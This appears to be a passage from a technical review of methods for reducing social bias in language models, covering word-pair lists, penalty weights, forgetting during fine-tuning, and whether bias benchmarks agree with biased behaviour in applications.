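The terms in a well-matched pair can still differ in when people use them, because writers mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", even though "nurse" is closer to "female" in their embedding. The list for sexual orientation pairs "transgender" with "cisgender", a word that most writers use only when the contrast matters. An unprejudiced model would still predict "transgender" more often, so here the log-probability penalty corrects a writing habit rather than a prejudice.

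The same habit may affect the vectors. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, with "female" further along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" cause this. Their equalising step centres each pair before adjusting it, because these two words would otherwise end up with identical vectors.

The choice of seed words, the pairs that define the bias, also makes a measurable difference here. Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran their crowd-worker test of the ten pairs on words with a stereotypical gender association. "Daughter" and "son" classified 91 per cent of these words correctly, and "she" and "he" 89 per cent. "Female" and "male", the most explicit pair, did worst of the ten, at 75 per cent. "Mary" and "John" did better on stereotypes (87 per cent) than on words that are gendered by definition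 (75 per cent), the largest gap in that direction of any pair. A developer who wants to remove stereotypes but keep gender that is part of a word's definition could reasonably prefer different pairs from one who wants to find everything related to gender.

### What the lists leave out

The third premise can fail because a list is too short or contains the wrong words. Barikeri and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between size and precision, and chose smaller, more precise lists. But precision doesn't easily justify some of the gaps. They searched Reddit for sentences about grandmothers and girlfriends, but neither word appears in their list of pairs, so the penalties don't compare "girlfriend" with "boyfriend". The printed list for race has an entry for "afroamerican" with no counterpart.

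Other words have no counterpart, so a parity penalty cannot compare them with anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues give "beard" and "uterus" as examples of words that are arguably gendered but impossible to pair. Singular "they" is also missing from the word pairs, so a model could satisfy a gender penalty perfectly and still hardly ever use "they" for a nonbinary person. Barikeri and colleagues also leave out stereotypes about combinations of identities, such as those specific to Black women.

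Expanding a word list automatically makes it less reliable. In cross-validation, the classifier that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to find more gendered words had an F-score of only 0.63. If its precision and recall were equal, more than a third of the words it marked as gendered were not, and it missed more than a third of those that were. Wrongly marking a stereotyped word as gendered leaves the stereotype in place, while missing a gendered word removes gender that is part of its meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe the choice of words as subjective and recommend adapting it to the application.

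Masoudian, Frohman and colleagues (2024), in *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, do without lists altogether. Their method is for classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a biography. For a document with vector z and correct class i, the loss is

L = L_task + λ ‖z − C_i‖ + L_centre

C_i is a running average of the document vectors in class i, and L_centre is the loss for classifying these averages. The middle term pulls all the documents of a class towards one point. If every biography of a nurse had the same vector, it would be impossible to tell from that vector whether a particular nurse was a man or a woman.

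The results are good by this standard. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a small network could recover the race label from BERT's vectors with 93.3 per cent accuracy before the treatment and 66.7 per cent after it, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Accuracy at detecting hate speech rose from 80.0 to 81.7 per cent. On biographies, accuracy at recovering gender fell from 67.0 to 59.2 per cent, while accuracy at predicting occupations barely changed. On both datasets, Masoudian and colleagues' method removed more of the group information than methods that had access to the group labels.

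But the method makes the members of a class look alike and leaves in place the stereotyped association between the class and the group, which the penalties are meant to weaken. If most nurses in the data are women, a vector that encodes only "nurse" still suggests a woman. Next-word prediction also has no obvious equivalent of a class, since many words can correctly follow the same context. Pulling together all the hidden states that precede "she" would discard what distinguishes those contexts.

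### Training towards a chosen distribution

When equality is the wrong target, a developer can choose another. In their October 2025 study, Shrestha and Srinivasan define bias as any deviation from a desired distribution, which may be an even split or the real shares of men and women in an occupation. They argue that a model that does not match reality may give false information. They mention health chatbots as an application where age and gender matter, but their experiments cover only occupations.

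For an occupation with target shares q(g) and model shares p(g), the loss is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

L = ½ Σ_g q(g) log [ q(g) / p(g) ]

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the target chosen for the loss. In the US, 92 per cent of dental assistants are women. A model with an even split between women and men would have zero loss if the target were equality, but a loss of 0.21 if the target were the real shares. A model that matched the real shares would be penalised only under the equality target.

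The log-probability penalty is easy to adapt to such a target. For dental assistants, the right log ratio, r* in the formula above, is log(0.92/0.08), or 2.44. The distance and projection penalties have no natural target, because labour statistics don't determine a difference between cosines. A developer would first have to convert the log ratio using the lengths of the vectors, which change during training.

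Shrestha and Srinivasan used 225 occupations from the 2024 US labour statistics: 90 dominated by men, 90 dominated by women and 45 with nearly even shares. They trained on 146 of them and tested on 45 others, averaging over five runs. Because the male-dominated occupations deviated most from the real shares in BERT-type models, they also tried an adaptive loss. It divides each category's loss by a running average of its recent values, so that no category dominates training, and gives less weight to categories with unstable losses. These are the divergences from the real shares, with the rise in language-modelling loss on Wikipedia text in brackets:

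| | Before | Plain loss | Adaptive loss with a language-modelling term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.107 | 0.039 (5.0%) | 0.043 (4.7%) |
| BERT-base | 0.136 | 0.048 (4.6%) | 0.045 (7.1%) |
| BERT-large | 0.076 | 0.030 (11.4%) | 0.027 (21.6%) |

The adaptive loss adds complexity for little overall gain, but its results are more even across categories. In BERT-base, the plain loss moved female-dominated occupations slightly further from the real shares (from 0.040 to 0.044), while the adaptive loss left them about where they were. With the adaptive loss alone, divergence in Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.123 to 0.057, a result similar to that of the larger Llama model described earlier. Training towards equality was easier and removed over 98 per cent of the divergence in all three BERT-type models.

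For these models, Shrestha and Srinivasan calculate the "shares" after dividing each word's probability by its probability when the occupation is hidden. For a single pair, if BERT predicts "he" 60 per cent of the time and "she" 40 per cent when it can't see the occupation, a perfectly even score means that it still predicts 60 and 40 after seeing "nurse". The occupation has no effect on the prediction, which is arguably a better definition of an unstereotyped model than equal probabilities. But the correction makes the real-world target harder to interpret. With the same starting point, a score of 92 to 8 for women corresponds to predicting "she" about 88 per cent of the time.

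Shrestha and Srinivasan recognise that training a model to reproduce real occupational shares also raises a moral problem, because those shares often reflect systemic inequality and the model can help to preserve it. They recommend justifying this target case by case and warn against using it to excuse unfair outcomes. The shares they use also describe one country in one year, so the model would need retraining as the workforce changes.

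### When fair answers depend on the group

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They call the ability to do so difference awareness. Of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models, they found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences.

Some bias tests concern questions of fact, such as which religious group could more reasonably claim asylum from persecution in a given country. Others concern questions of value, such as whether a stereotype is more harmful when applied to one group than to another. A third kind compares associations, such as the occupations a model generates for "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. The bias penalties belong with this third kind because they compare associations and assume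 that these should be equal.

The new test suite has eight benchmarks, four on facts and four on values. Each has 1,000 questions where the right answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it treats them alike. The difference-awareness score is the share of the first 1,000 that the model answers correctly. A model that always chose equal treatment would score zero. A second score is used to catch models that distinguish too readily. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of correct distinctions and wrong distinctions on the other 1,000 questions.

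Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new scores. Across ten models, those with better general knowledge did better on the second new score but not on the first, difference awareness. Instructing three of the larger models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every test. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was.

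More recent models have the same weakness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on the four value benchmarks, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6. Asking a model to reconsider its answer lowered difference awareness in 33 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model first decides whether group membership is relevant and then answers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions about whether to help a group enter an occupation, the percentages of correct answers were as follows (the second column follows from the published overall accuracy):

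| | Groups should be treated differently | Groups should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.8 | 44.0 |
| Asked to reconsider | 24.8 | 90.7 |
| Two-step prompt | 89.7 | 14.0 |
| Two-step prompt, correct first step supplied | 91.6 | 80.2 |

The "Asked to reconsider" row is an average over three follow-up requests, one of which just repeats the question. Reconsidering and the two-step prompt mostly reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. The last row supports this only in part. The model answered well when told whether the group mattered, but when it had to decide, it labelled the group relevant in 96.7 per cent of questions, when the group was relevant in only half.

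Neither study tested a training penalty, so the comparison is indirect. But a context-aware penalty also requires judging, at every position where it might apply, whether a difference is legitimate. If a recent model cannot make that judgment reliably when prompted directly, a list of words is unlikely to do better.

### The case for equality

These results also support keeping equality as the default. Wang and colleagues stress that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination, and that it presents group differences as fixed and legitimate. Some of the answers they count as correct also depend on contested values. The occupation questions assume that an underrepresented group deserves extra help, so a reader who rejects affirmative action would mark them differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose. A parity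 penalty also involves value judgements, but they are simpler and easier to check.

Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that a biased embedding may contain useful statistics, such as the fact that most programmers are men. They recommended erring on the side of neutrality, because a system that relies on such statistics can amplify the inequality they reflect. A statistic about a group is also a poor guide to an individual. For example, 92 per cent of dental assistants are women, so a model that refers to every dental assistant as "she" uses the wrong pronoun for all the men in the job.

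In most of this section's counterexamples, something in the sentence justifies the difference, such as a pregnancy, a sister or a legal rule. "The nurse said that" contains no such detail, so the case for treating "he" and "she" alike is strong. A system can also do this without giving them equal probabilities. For the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", whose pronoun has no gender, Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" and lets the user choose.

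## How strong the penalty should be, and what it costs in language ability

A developer who accepts equality as the target must still decide how much weight to give it relative to predicting text well. Published penalty weights are a poor guide because they range from 0.001 to 100,000 times the weight of the language-modelling loss.

### Why weights from different papers are not comparable

| Penalty | What it adds up | Where it applies | Weight relative to the language-modelling loss |
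|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, 2019 | squared components of all neutral words | embedding table, once per training step | 0.001 to 1 |
| Log-probability, 2019 | log ratios, averaged over 223 pairs | every position | 0.01 to 2 |
| Log-probability, 2021 | log ratios, averaged over the pairs that contain the next word | target terms | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Distance, 2021 | gaps between cosines, summed over all pairs | attribute terms | 1,000 to 100,000 |
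| Projection, 2021 | components, summed over the bias directions | attribute terms | 1,000 to 100,000 |

Barikeri and colleagues (2021) weighted both losses, trying 0.001 and 0.01 for the language-modelling loss (λ_LM) and 10, 50 and 100 for the debiasing loss (λ_D). The strength of their penalty is therefore the ratio of λ_D to λ_LM.

These weights multiply different quantities. A log ratio has no upper limit, a difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2, and a projection grows with the length of the hidden state. The distance penalty also sums over all the listed pairs, sixteen for gender but only four for Jews and Christians, so the same weight can be about four times as strong for gender. The effect of a single penalty on perplexity can also vary with the text. Bordia and Bowman found that a weight of 1 raised perplexity by 0.1 per cent on the Penn Treebank and by 2.8 per cent on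 WikiText-2.

A penalty's overall strength also depends on how many times it is applied, so the weights alone don't determine which penalty is stronger. At the largest weight that Qian and colleagues tried, each pair counts for 2/223, or about 0.009, at each position. The smallest ratio in the 2021 search gives a single pair a weight of 1,000, which is over 100,000 times as much. But Qian and colleagues applied their penalty at 8.25 million positions for up to 150 epochs, while the 2021 penalty is applied only about 1,440 times in two epochs on 720 phrases, assuming one target term per phrase.

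### What a ratio of 1,000 does

The gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to a word's score is P(w) − 1 for the word that actually comes next and P(w) for every other word, so its magnitude is never larger than 1. Where the log-probability penalty applies to a single unequal pair, its gradient is λ for one word's score and −λ for the other's, however small the gap between them. When λ is 1,000, the penalty's gradient for these two scores is therefore at least 1,000 times as large as that of the language-modelling loss.

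This is far more than necessary. As calculated earlier, a ratio of one half is enough for the ideal model to give two paired words equal probabilities in every context, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 cannot make them more equal.

Extra weight on the penalty can harm a real network's predictions of other words, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. The penalty uses the absolute value of the gap between the pair's scores, so it pulls at full strength until the gap is exactly zero. A typical update therefore overshoots, and the next one moves back. The language-modelling loss has almost no influence on the direction of these steps, and their side effects on other words can build up. An ideal model could equalise the pair and still predict everything else as well as before, because the penalty does not depend on the scores of other words.

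Barikeri and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Multiplying both losses by ten therefore changes almost nothing, so λ_LM = 0.001 with λ_D = 10 is nearly the same setting as λ_LM = 0.01 with λ_D = 100. Adam also limits the damage a large λ_D can do, because at their learning rate of 0.00005 each parameter moves by at most about 0.00005 per update, or about 0.018 over 360 updates.

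All this assumes that both loss weights apply to the whole text, but the paper defines the weighted sum only for positions where a listed term occurs. If the language-modelling loss keeps its full weight everywhere else, the penalty has only 10 to 100 times the weight of each of those other predictions. In a phrase of fifteen tokens, the fourteen unpenalised predictions would still have some influence on the model's shared parameters.

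### How a penalty damages a model

Fine-tuning on a small corpus can make a model forget whatever the corpus does not cover. Qian and colleagues largely avoided this problem, because their model started with pre-trained word vectors but learned everything else from the text their language-modelling loss covered. All three of the 2021 penalties are vulnerable to it. When the fine-tuning corpus is 720 stereotyped phrases from Reddit, the loss does not rise if an update that equalises "muslim" and "christian" also makes the model worse at writing about cooking. The log-probability version probably suffered most, since only it drastically raised perplexity on ordinary Reddit utterances.

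A penalty can also erase useful distinctions between target terms. The log-probability and distance penalties both drop to zero if the two words of a pair get the same output embedding (and, in models that add a constant to each word's score, the same constant). The projection penalty does not reward this, because it ignores how far apart the words are. The risk is greatest with the log-probability penalty, because it applies exactly where one of the two words is the correct next word and so opposes what the model could learn there about the difference between them.

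Finally, a penalty can shrink or distort the vectors. Shrinking is mainly a risk with Bordia and Bowman's penalty, which a model can lower by shortening the embeddings of neutral words. Distortion is a risk with all three penalties. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hidden state (−0.5, 1) gave "she" a higher score than "he". Suppose "hospital" has the output embedding (−1, 0) and so a score of 0.5. Rotating the hidden state to (0, 1.12) makes "she" and "he" equally probable, but it also lowers the score of "hospital" to 0, which makes it 39 per cent less probable relative to any word whose score stays the same. The distance penalty probably carries the greatest risk of distortion, because it constrains the hidden state for every listed pair at once, while the log-probability penalty usually covers one pair and the projection penalty covers only the leading directions.

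### Forgetting can lower the bias score by itself

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, tried to separate the effect of a fairness objective from the effect of forgetting. They fine-tuned BERT-base and Llama-3.2-1B on 10,000 samples each of three kinds of news text: text with its gendered words swapped, text with its original gendered words, and text without gendered words. Training on swapped text is a form of counterfactual augmentation, so the study did not test a penalty. They measured bias with StereoSet's gender score, forgetting with perplexity, and usefulness with accuracy on a sentiment classification task.

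Training BERT on the swapped text brought its stereotype score to the ideal value of 50 and kept it there. Training on the text without gendered words also brought the score to 50, but then pushed it towards the opposite stereotype. Even training on the original, stereotyped text lowered the score. So a model can reach 50 partly by forgetting what it knew, without learning anything about fairness.

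Swapped and unswapped text raised BERT's perplexity equally, so swapping the gendered words did not affect how much it forgot. Text without gendered words caused much more forgetting, which increased with the amount of this text Liu and colleagues used. Accuracy on the sentiment task closely followed perplexity. Adding ordinary text to the swapped text, a common remedy for forgetting, worsened both perplexity and accuracy. The three kinds of text differed much less in their effects on Llama.

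However, the training ran for up to 400 epochs, or 250,000 updates at a batch size of 16, while the penalised versions of DialoGPT were trained for only a few hundred updates. The results show that long fine-tuning can have these effects, but not how large they would be after a short run.

Liu and colleagues also argue that swapping gendered words disturbs neutral phrases such as "pay with cash". Their evidence is that the larger of a phrase's cosine similarities to "she" and "he" fell during training on swapped text. This measure is weak because a phrase with similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 scores higher than one with 0.5 and 0.1, although only the second is closer to one gender.

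### Holding the model near its original

The other common remedy is a retention term, which penalises changes in the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues tried one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. It hardly affected forgetting or fairness in BERT. In Llama, it prevented the model from learning the fairness goal, and perplexity still rose from 19 to 40.

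A short calculation makes the BERT result unsurprising. Let p₀ be the original model's distribution in some context, q the distribution in the fine-tuning text and p the new model's distribution. If the retention term is β · KL(p₀‖p), the total loss is lowest at

p = (q + βp₀) / (1 + β)

The best prediction is a weighted average of the original model's prediction and the new text. If the original model gives "she" a probability of 0.2 and the new text 0.8, the best value is 0.75 for β = 0.1 and 0.79 for β = 0.01. Such weights barely hold the model back, so they should not have stopped Llama from learning the fairness goal either. One possible explanation is that the term added up differences over many tokens instead of averaging them. That would make its real weight much larger, so the printed weight would be misleading here too.

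The formula also shows that a retention term applied to the debiasing text itself pulls the model back towards the predictions that the training is supposed to change. *BiasEdit* largely avoids this conflict by applying its retention loss to sentences with a nonsensical word, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", and its debiasing loss to the sensible versions. It gives the retention loss between one and five times the weight of the debiasing loss. In the 2021 experiments, the loss that preserved language ability had at most a thousandth of the penalty's weight wherever a penalty applied.

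*BiasEdit* also reports the effect of the retention loss on Gemma-2B. Without it, the StereoSet language score fell by 28 to 62 points, depending on the type of bias. With it, the score fell by only 4 to 5. Llama-3-8B, the largest model, did less well. Its gender stereotype score improved from 72.25 to 49.18, but its language score fell from 95.81 to 82.39. Random choices would give a language score of 50, so the model lost more than a quarter of its margin over chance, even though the retention loss trains on the same kind of sentence that the language score uses. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, dropped from 70.0 to 65.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion that the method does little or no harm is fair for GPT-2 medium, whose accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by less than half a point, but too generous for Llama.

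At test time, the small editor networks calculate each change to the weights from a batch of test sentences, and *BiasEdit* averages its bias scores over these edits. The scores therefore measure how well the method equalises sentences it has been given, which is easier than debiasing a model for sentences it has not seen.

### Training fewer parameters

*BiasEdit* also limits damage by changing very few weights. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, it edits one layer in each of the last two. Edits to the first few blocks lowered the language score much more, especially in Llama and Mistral. The paper suggests this is because early blocks handle basic features of language, so any disturbance there spreads through all the later ones.

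Wang and Demberg's prefix-tuning, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged, also raised perplexity less than full fine-tuning with the same losses. But training only a few weights does not guarantee that the model keeps its language ability. Without the retention loss, *BiasEdit* severely damaged the language score even though it edited equally few layers.

### Changing the text or the objective

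In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss in language ability to unnatural training text. They swap the gendered words, have Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite each sentence with more context, and discard the 30 per cent of rewrites whose meaning the smaller model is most uncertain about.

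| | BERT stereotype score | BERT language score | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain augmentation | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Rewritten text | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The rewritten text preserved most of the language score and reduced bias slightly more than plain augmentation. This is consistent with the finding that extra text increases forgetting, because Parihar and colleagues changed the text's quality as well as its amount. The approach should also work with a penalty, since the language-modelling loss can preserve only what the training text contains. In BERT, however, bias fell by only about two points, so there was little trade-off to solve.

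Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, do without a penalty weight altogether. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all sentences. Distributionally robust training instead concentrates on the groups of sentences that the model predicts worst. In its basic form, it minimises

max_g (average loss on group g)

RobustDebias uses a small network to sort sentences into six groups and trains on the largest losses in each. The network gives more weight to sentences about types of bias that are rare in the data. The training text is about 157,000 template sentences about gender, race and religion, in which BERT-type models have to fill in the word for the social group.

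| | Stereotype score, ordinary fine-tuning | Stereotype score, RobustDebias | Language score, ordinary fine-tuning | Language score, RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 | 52.25 | 83.78 | 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 54.91 | 89.12 | 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 53.78 | 85.63 | 87.61 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 55.92 | 87.63 | 87.69 |

Bias fell in all four models with no drop in the language score. These results are relative to ordinary fine-tuning on the same templates, not to the original models. Most of the gain comes from robust training in general, since an earlier method that groups sentences without any information about bias came within about a point of these stereotype scores.

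Gandhi and colleagues also compared RobustDebias with four other ways of debiasing BERT. RobustDebias had the best stereotype and language scores on StereoSet, but its CrowS-Pairs score for race, 56.67, was the furthest from 50 of the five. Auto-Debias, which has no language-modelling term, scored only 63.71 for language. None of these scores measures fluency in longer text, where training on templates would be most likely to do harm.

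### Choosing a weight

Since published weights don't transfer, a developer has to find one for each combination of model, penalty and corpus. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Measure the original model.** As Barikeri and colleagues advise, measure bias both before and after training, because debiasing can create an anti-stereotypical bias in a model that had no significant bias to begin with. If the original bias is negligible, the best weight is zero.
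2. **Put the two losses on the same scale.** Average the penalty over pairs and positions, then compare the lengths of the two gradients on a few batches. Start with a weight that makes the penalty's gradient about a tenth as long as the other, and increase it by a factor of about three at a time.
3. **Include a run with a weight of zero.** This run uses the same text and the same number of updates but no penalty. If its bias score falls as well, that part of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, and possibly from forgetting.
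4. **Measure language ability on other text.** Perplexity on the debiasing corpus can improve while the model forgets everything else. The test should use general text and some tasks without further training, which could hide the damage. It should also include sentences where paired terms ought to differ, such as one about a hijab.
5. **Set a limit on the damage in advance.** Then choose the smallest weight beyond which bias stops falling noticeably, provided that it stays within the limit.
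6. **Repeat the best settings with several random seeds.** Report the final result on test sentences that played no part in the choice.

In Qian and colleagues' results, a limit of a 2 per cent rise in perplexity, from 117.8 to 120.2, would rule out a weight of 0.5 (120.3) but allow 0.8 (119.8). A stronger penalty is unlikely to do less damage, so this difference is probably noise, and choosing a weight requires more than one run at each.

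Combining bias and ability into one score is a poor substitute for a limit. StereoSet's ICAT multiplies the language score by min(s, 100 − s)/50, where s is the stereotype score. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets an ICAT of 72. So does a model with scores of 72 and 50, even though its language score's margin over chance is 45 per cent smaller. For gender in Llama-3-8B, the edits in *BiasEdit* raise ICAT from 53 to 81 despite the large drop in the language score. A developer who chose the weight by ICAT alone could easily end up with a much less capable model.

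## Whether a lower bias score means less biased behaviour

Developers need a bias score to tune the penalty weight against. In most of the studies so far, that score comes from the model's vectors or from its probabilities for a fixed list of words. But users see only the text the model writes, so the score must rise and fall with bias in that text to be useful.

### When the penalty and the test measure the same thing

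If a test uses the same formula and word list as the penalty, a lower score mainly shows that the optimiser reduced the penalty. The template scores of Qian and colleagues had this problem, falling almost to zero at a penalty weight that changed the generated text much less.

A newer example is *LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025). They combined 262 occupations with nine templates to make prompts such as "The nurse smiled because", and scored a model by the average gap between its probabilities for "he" and "she" as the next word. They then fine-tuned the model on two fifths of these prompts, using a loss on the same two probabilities, and tested it on another two fifths. They appear to have split the prompts at random, so the training and test sets share the same templates and almost all the occupations.

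When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, the gap fell from 0.28–0.35, depending on prompt length, to 0.01–0.02, so by this score the bias was nearly gone. But the model had also stopped using gender where the sentence specified it. On prompts with a hint such as "his" or "her", which makes one pronoun correct, the probability of the matching pronoun minus that of the other fell from 0.53 to 0.01. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 72.4 to 73.0 per cent, so a standard capability check would not have revealed the damage.

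The paper's preferred method trains only the block of layers that changes the hidden state most, which in Qwen2.5-7B is the last block. Training that block reduced the gap to about 0.1 and raised the hint score to 0.67. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.2 to 36.9 per cent, which the paper calls a slight decline. The gap also shrank in Llama 3 8B and the chat model Vicuna-7B, but the hint score fell from 0.53 to 0.39 in Llama and from 0.74 to 0.66 in Vicuna.

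The score does not measure how much probability the model leaves for words other than the two pronouns. After a prompt about a nurse, the original Llama 3 8B gave "he" a probability of 0.05 and "she" 0.50, which left 0.45 for all other words. After training, the probabilities were almost equal, at 0.501 and 0.498, which left only 0.001 for words such as "the", "they" or a name. The printed loss is the sum of the two probabilities, and minimising that would push both towards zero. Since both ended near one half, the code probably minimises the sum of their negative logarithms instead. The log-probability penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it does not inherently take probability from other words. Taking probability from other words may also explain the better hint score in Qwen. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 differ by 0.5, but if they are scaled up to sum to 1, they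 differ by 0.71.

### Embedding scores and bias in applications

A bias measure is intrinsic if it uses a model's vectors or probabilities, and extrinsic if it compares how well an application works for different groups. Before 2020, many papers reduced an intrinsic score and assumed that this would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

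Their intrinsic measure was the association effect, the same kind of test that Lauscher and colleagues used for DebiasNet. They used two methods to make word embeddings less or more biased. The first was to drop up to 5 per cent of the training text, removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken the stereotype or ones like "She was a talented analyst" to strengthen it. The second was to adjust finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They then trained an application on each version of the embedding and measured the difference in precision or recall between groups.

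The applications were coreference resolution in English (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. With two embedding algorithms and several versions of the association test, this gave 32 comparisons. Most showed no clear positive correlation, whereas all 32 would if the intrinsic score were a dependable guide.

The link between bias score and behaviour was clearest for coreference with word2vec vectors, where there was a moderate positive correlation for both precision and recall. This was also the easiest case, since the association test and the coreference test both use common career words. The correlation disappeared with fastText vectors, which are built from word fragments. For English hate speech, adjusting the vectors gave a moderate positive correlation with the gap in recall, while changing the training text gave a moderate negative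 one. In Spanish, there was no overall positive correlation for bias against women or migrants.

Even the direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. With unmodified fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same kind of tweets, it was 4 points lower for men.

This result casts more doubt on the distance penalty than on the other two, because the distance penalty and the association effect are both built from differences between cosines. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test projection methods. They expected these to change the score only superficially, since stereotyped words still cluster after projection. However, their experiments used frozen word vectors and classifiers, so they do not show whether the result holds for a model that generates text.

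### Three benchmarks, three rankings

Intrinsic scores do not always agree with one another either. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using a sentence-level association test, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. None of the methods was a training penalty, but two remove directions from the model's representations. These are INLP (described earlier) and SentenceDebias, which extends hard debiasing to sentences. The other three were counterfactual augmentation, extra dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and Self-Debias. Self-Debias changes only how the model generates text, by lowering the probability of words that become more likely after a prompt that invites discrimination.

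These are the results for gender bias in GPT-2, where the ideal is 0 for the association test and 50 for the two benchmarks:

| | Association test | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.113 | 62.65 | 56.87 | 30.2 |
| Augmentation | 0.480 | 64.02 | 56.87 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 0.476 | 63.35 | 57.63 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 0.119 | 60.17 | 53.44 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.05 | 56.11 | 65.5 |
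| Self-Debias | – | 60.84 | 56.11 | 31.9 |

SentenceDebias scored best on StereoSet, but it more than doubled the association score and the perplexity. It improved the CrowS-Pairs score by 0.76 points, equivalent to two of the 262 sentence pairs about gender. All four methods that the association test can measure made the association score worse, although GPT-2 had shown no significant bias on that test before debiasing. Meade and colleagues take that initial result as a reason to doubt the test, since other benchmarks do find bias in the model.

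Results for one type of bias also did not reliably predict results for another. In BERT, INLP improved the CrowS-Pairs score for gender from 57.25 to 51.15 but worsened the race score from 62.33 to 67.96. The religion part of CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs, so a model with no preference could easily score between 40 and 60. SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.86 to 35.24, which is too large a change to be due to chance but left the score slightly further from 50, the score that indicates no preference.

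Self-Debias was the most consistent method. Meade and colleagues stress that all three benchmarks can only detect bias, so a good score does not prove that a model is unbiased.

### One bias down, another up

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments with four methods on ten models and found that reducing one type of bias often increased others. Each experiment has one StereoSet result for the type of bias it targeted and three for the other types.

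The main measure was ICAT, which combines the stereotype score with the language score. ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6 per cent). Of the 480 ICAT scores for other biases, 31.5 per cent worsened significantly. If those losses were independent, about two in three experiments would have worsened the score for at least one untargeted bias. On average, some methods lowered even the targeted score. Those aimed at profession bias lowered ICAT for professions by 3.16 points, and those aimed at race bias lowered it by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for professions. ICAT doesn't separate language ability from bias, so some of these declines reflect lost language ability rather than added bias.

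The stereotype score alone shows each method's effect more clearly. It fell for the targeted bias in 72.5 per cent of runs with BiasEdit, 45 per cent with an instruction in the prompt, 42.5 per cent when the researchers subtracted a bias direction in the last five layers, and 35 per cent when they subtracted it in one layer. A method with no effect would lower the score about half the time, so only BiasEdit did better than chance. BiasEdit was also the only one of the four methods that trained on StereoSet examples, and its loss equalises the same probabilities that the stereotype score compares.

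The two subtraction methods come closest to testing projection on newer models, and three of the ten models were instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests). But the implementation may have put projection at a disadvantage. Chand and colleagues computed the bias direction from the final layer's hidden states and removed it from earlier layers, where the same attribute may have a somewhat different direction. Subtraction also leaves the weights unchanged, so the rest of the model can't adapt as it can when a penalty is applied during training.

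### Does bias in the model survive prompting?

Most people now adapt a model by writing a prompt. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work found little connection between internal and applied bias partly because it measured the two in unrelated ways. That work also concentrated on fine-tuned BERT-type models. They use the same measure for both, on WinoBias sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun.

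For each of 40 occupations, the bias score is how much more often the model picks that occupation when the pronoun is male than when it is female. The internal version of the score uses the model's own continuation of the text, and the prompted version uses its answer to a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. Across occupations, the two versions correlated at 0.94 or higher in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B models. On a question-answering test for other kinds of bias, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

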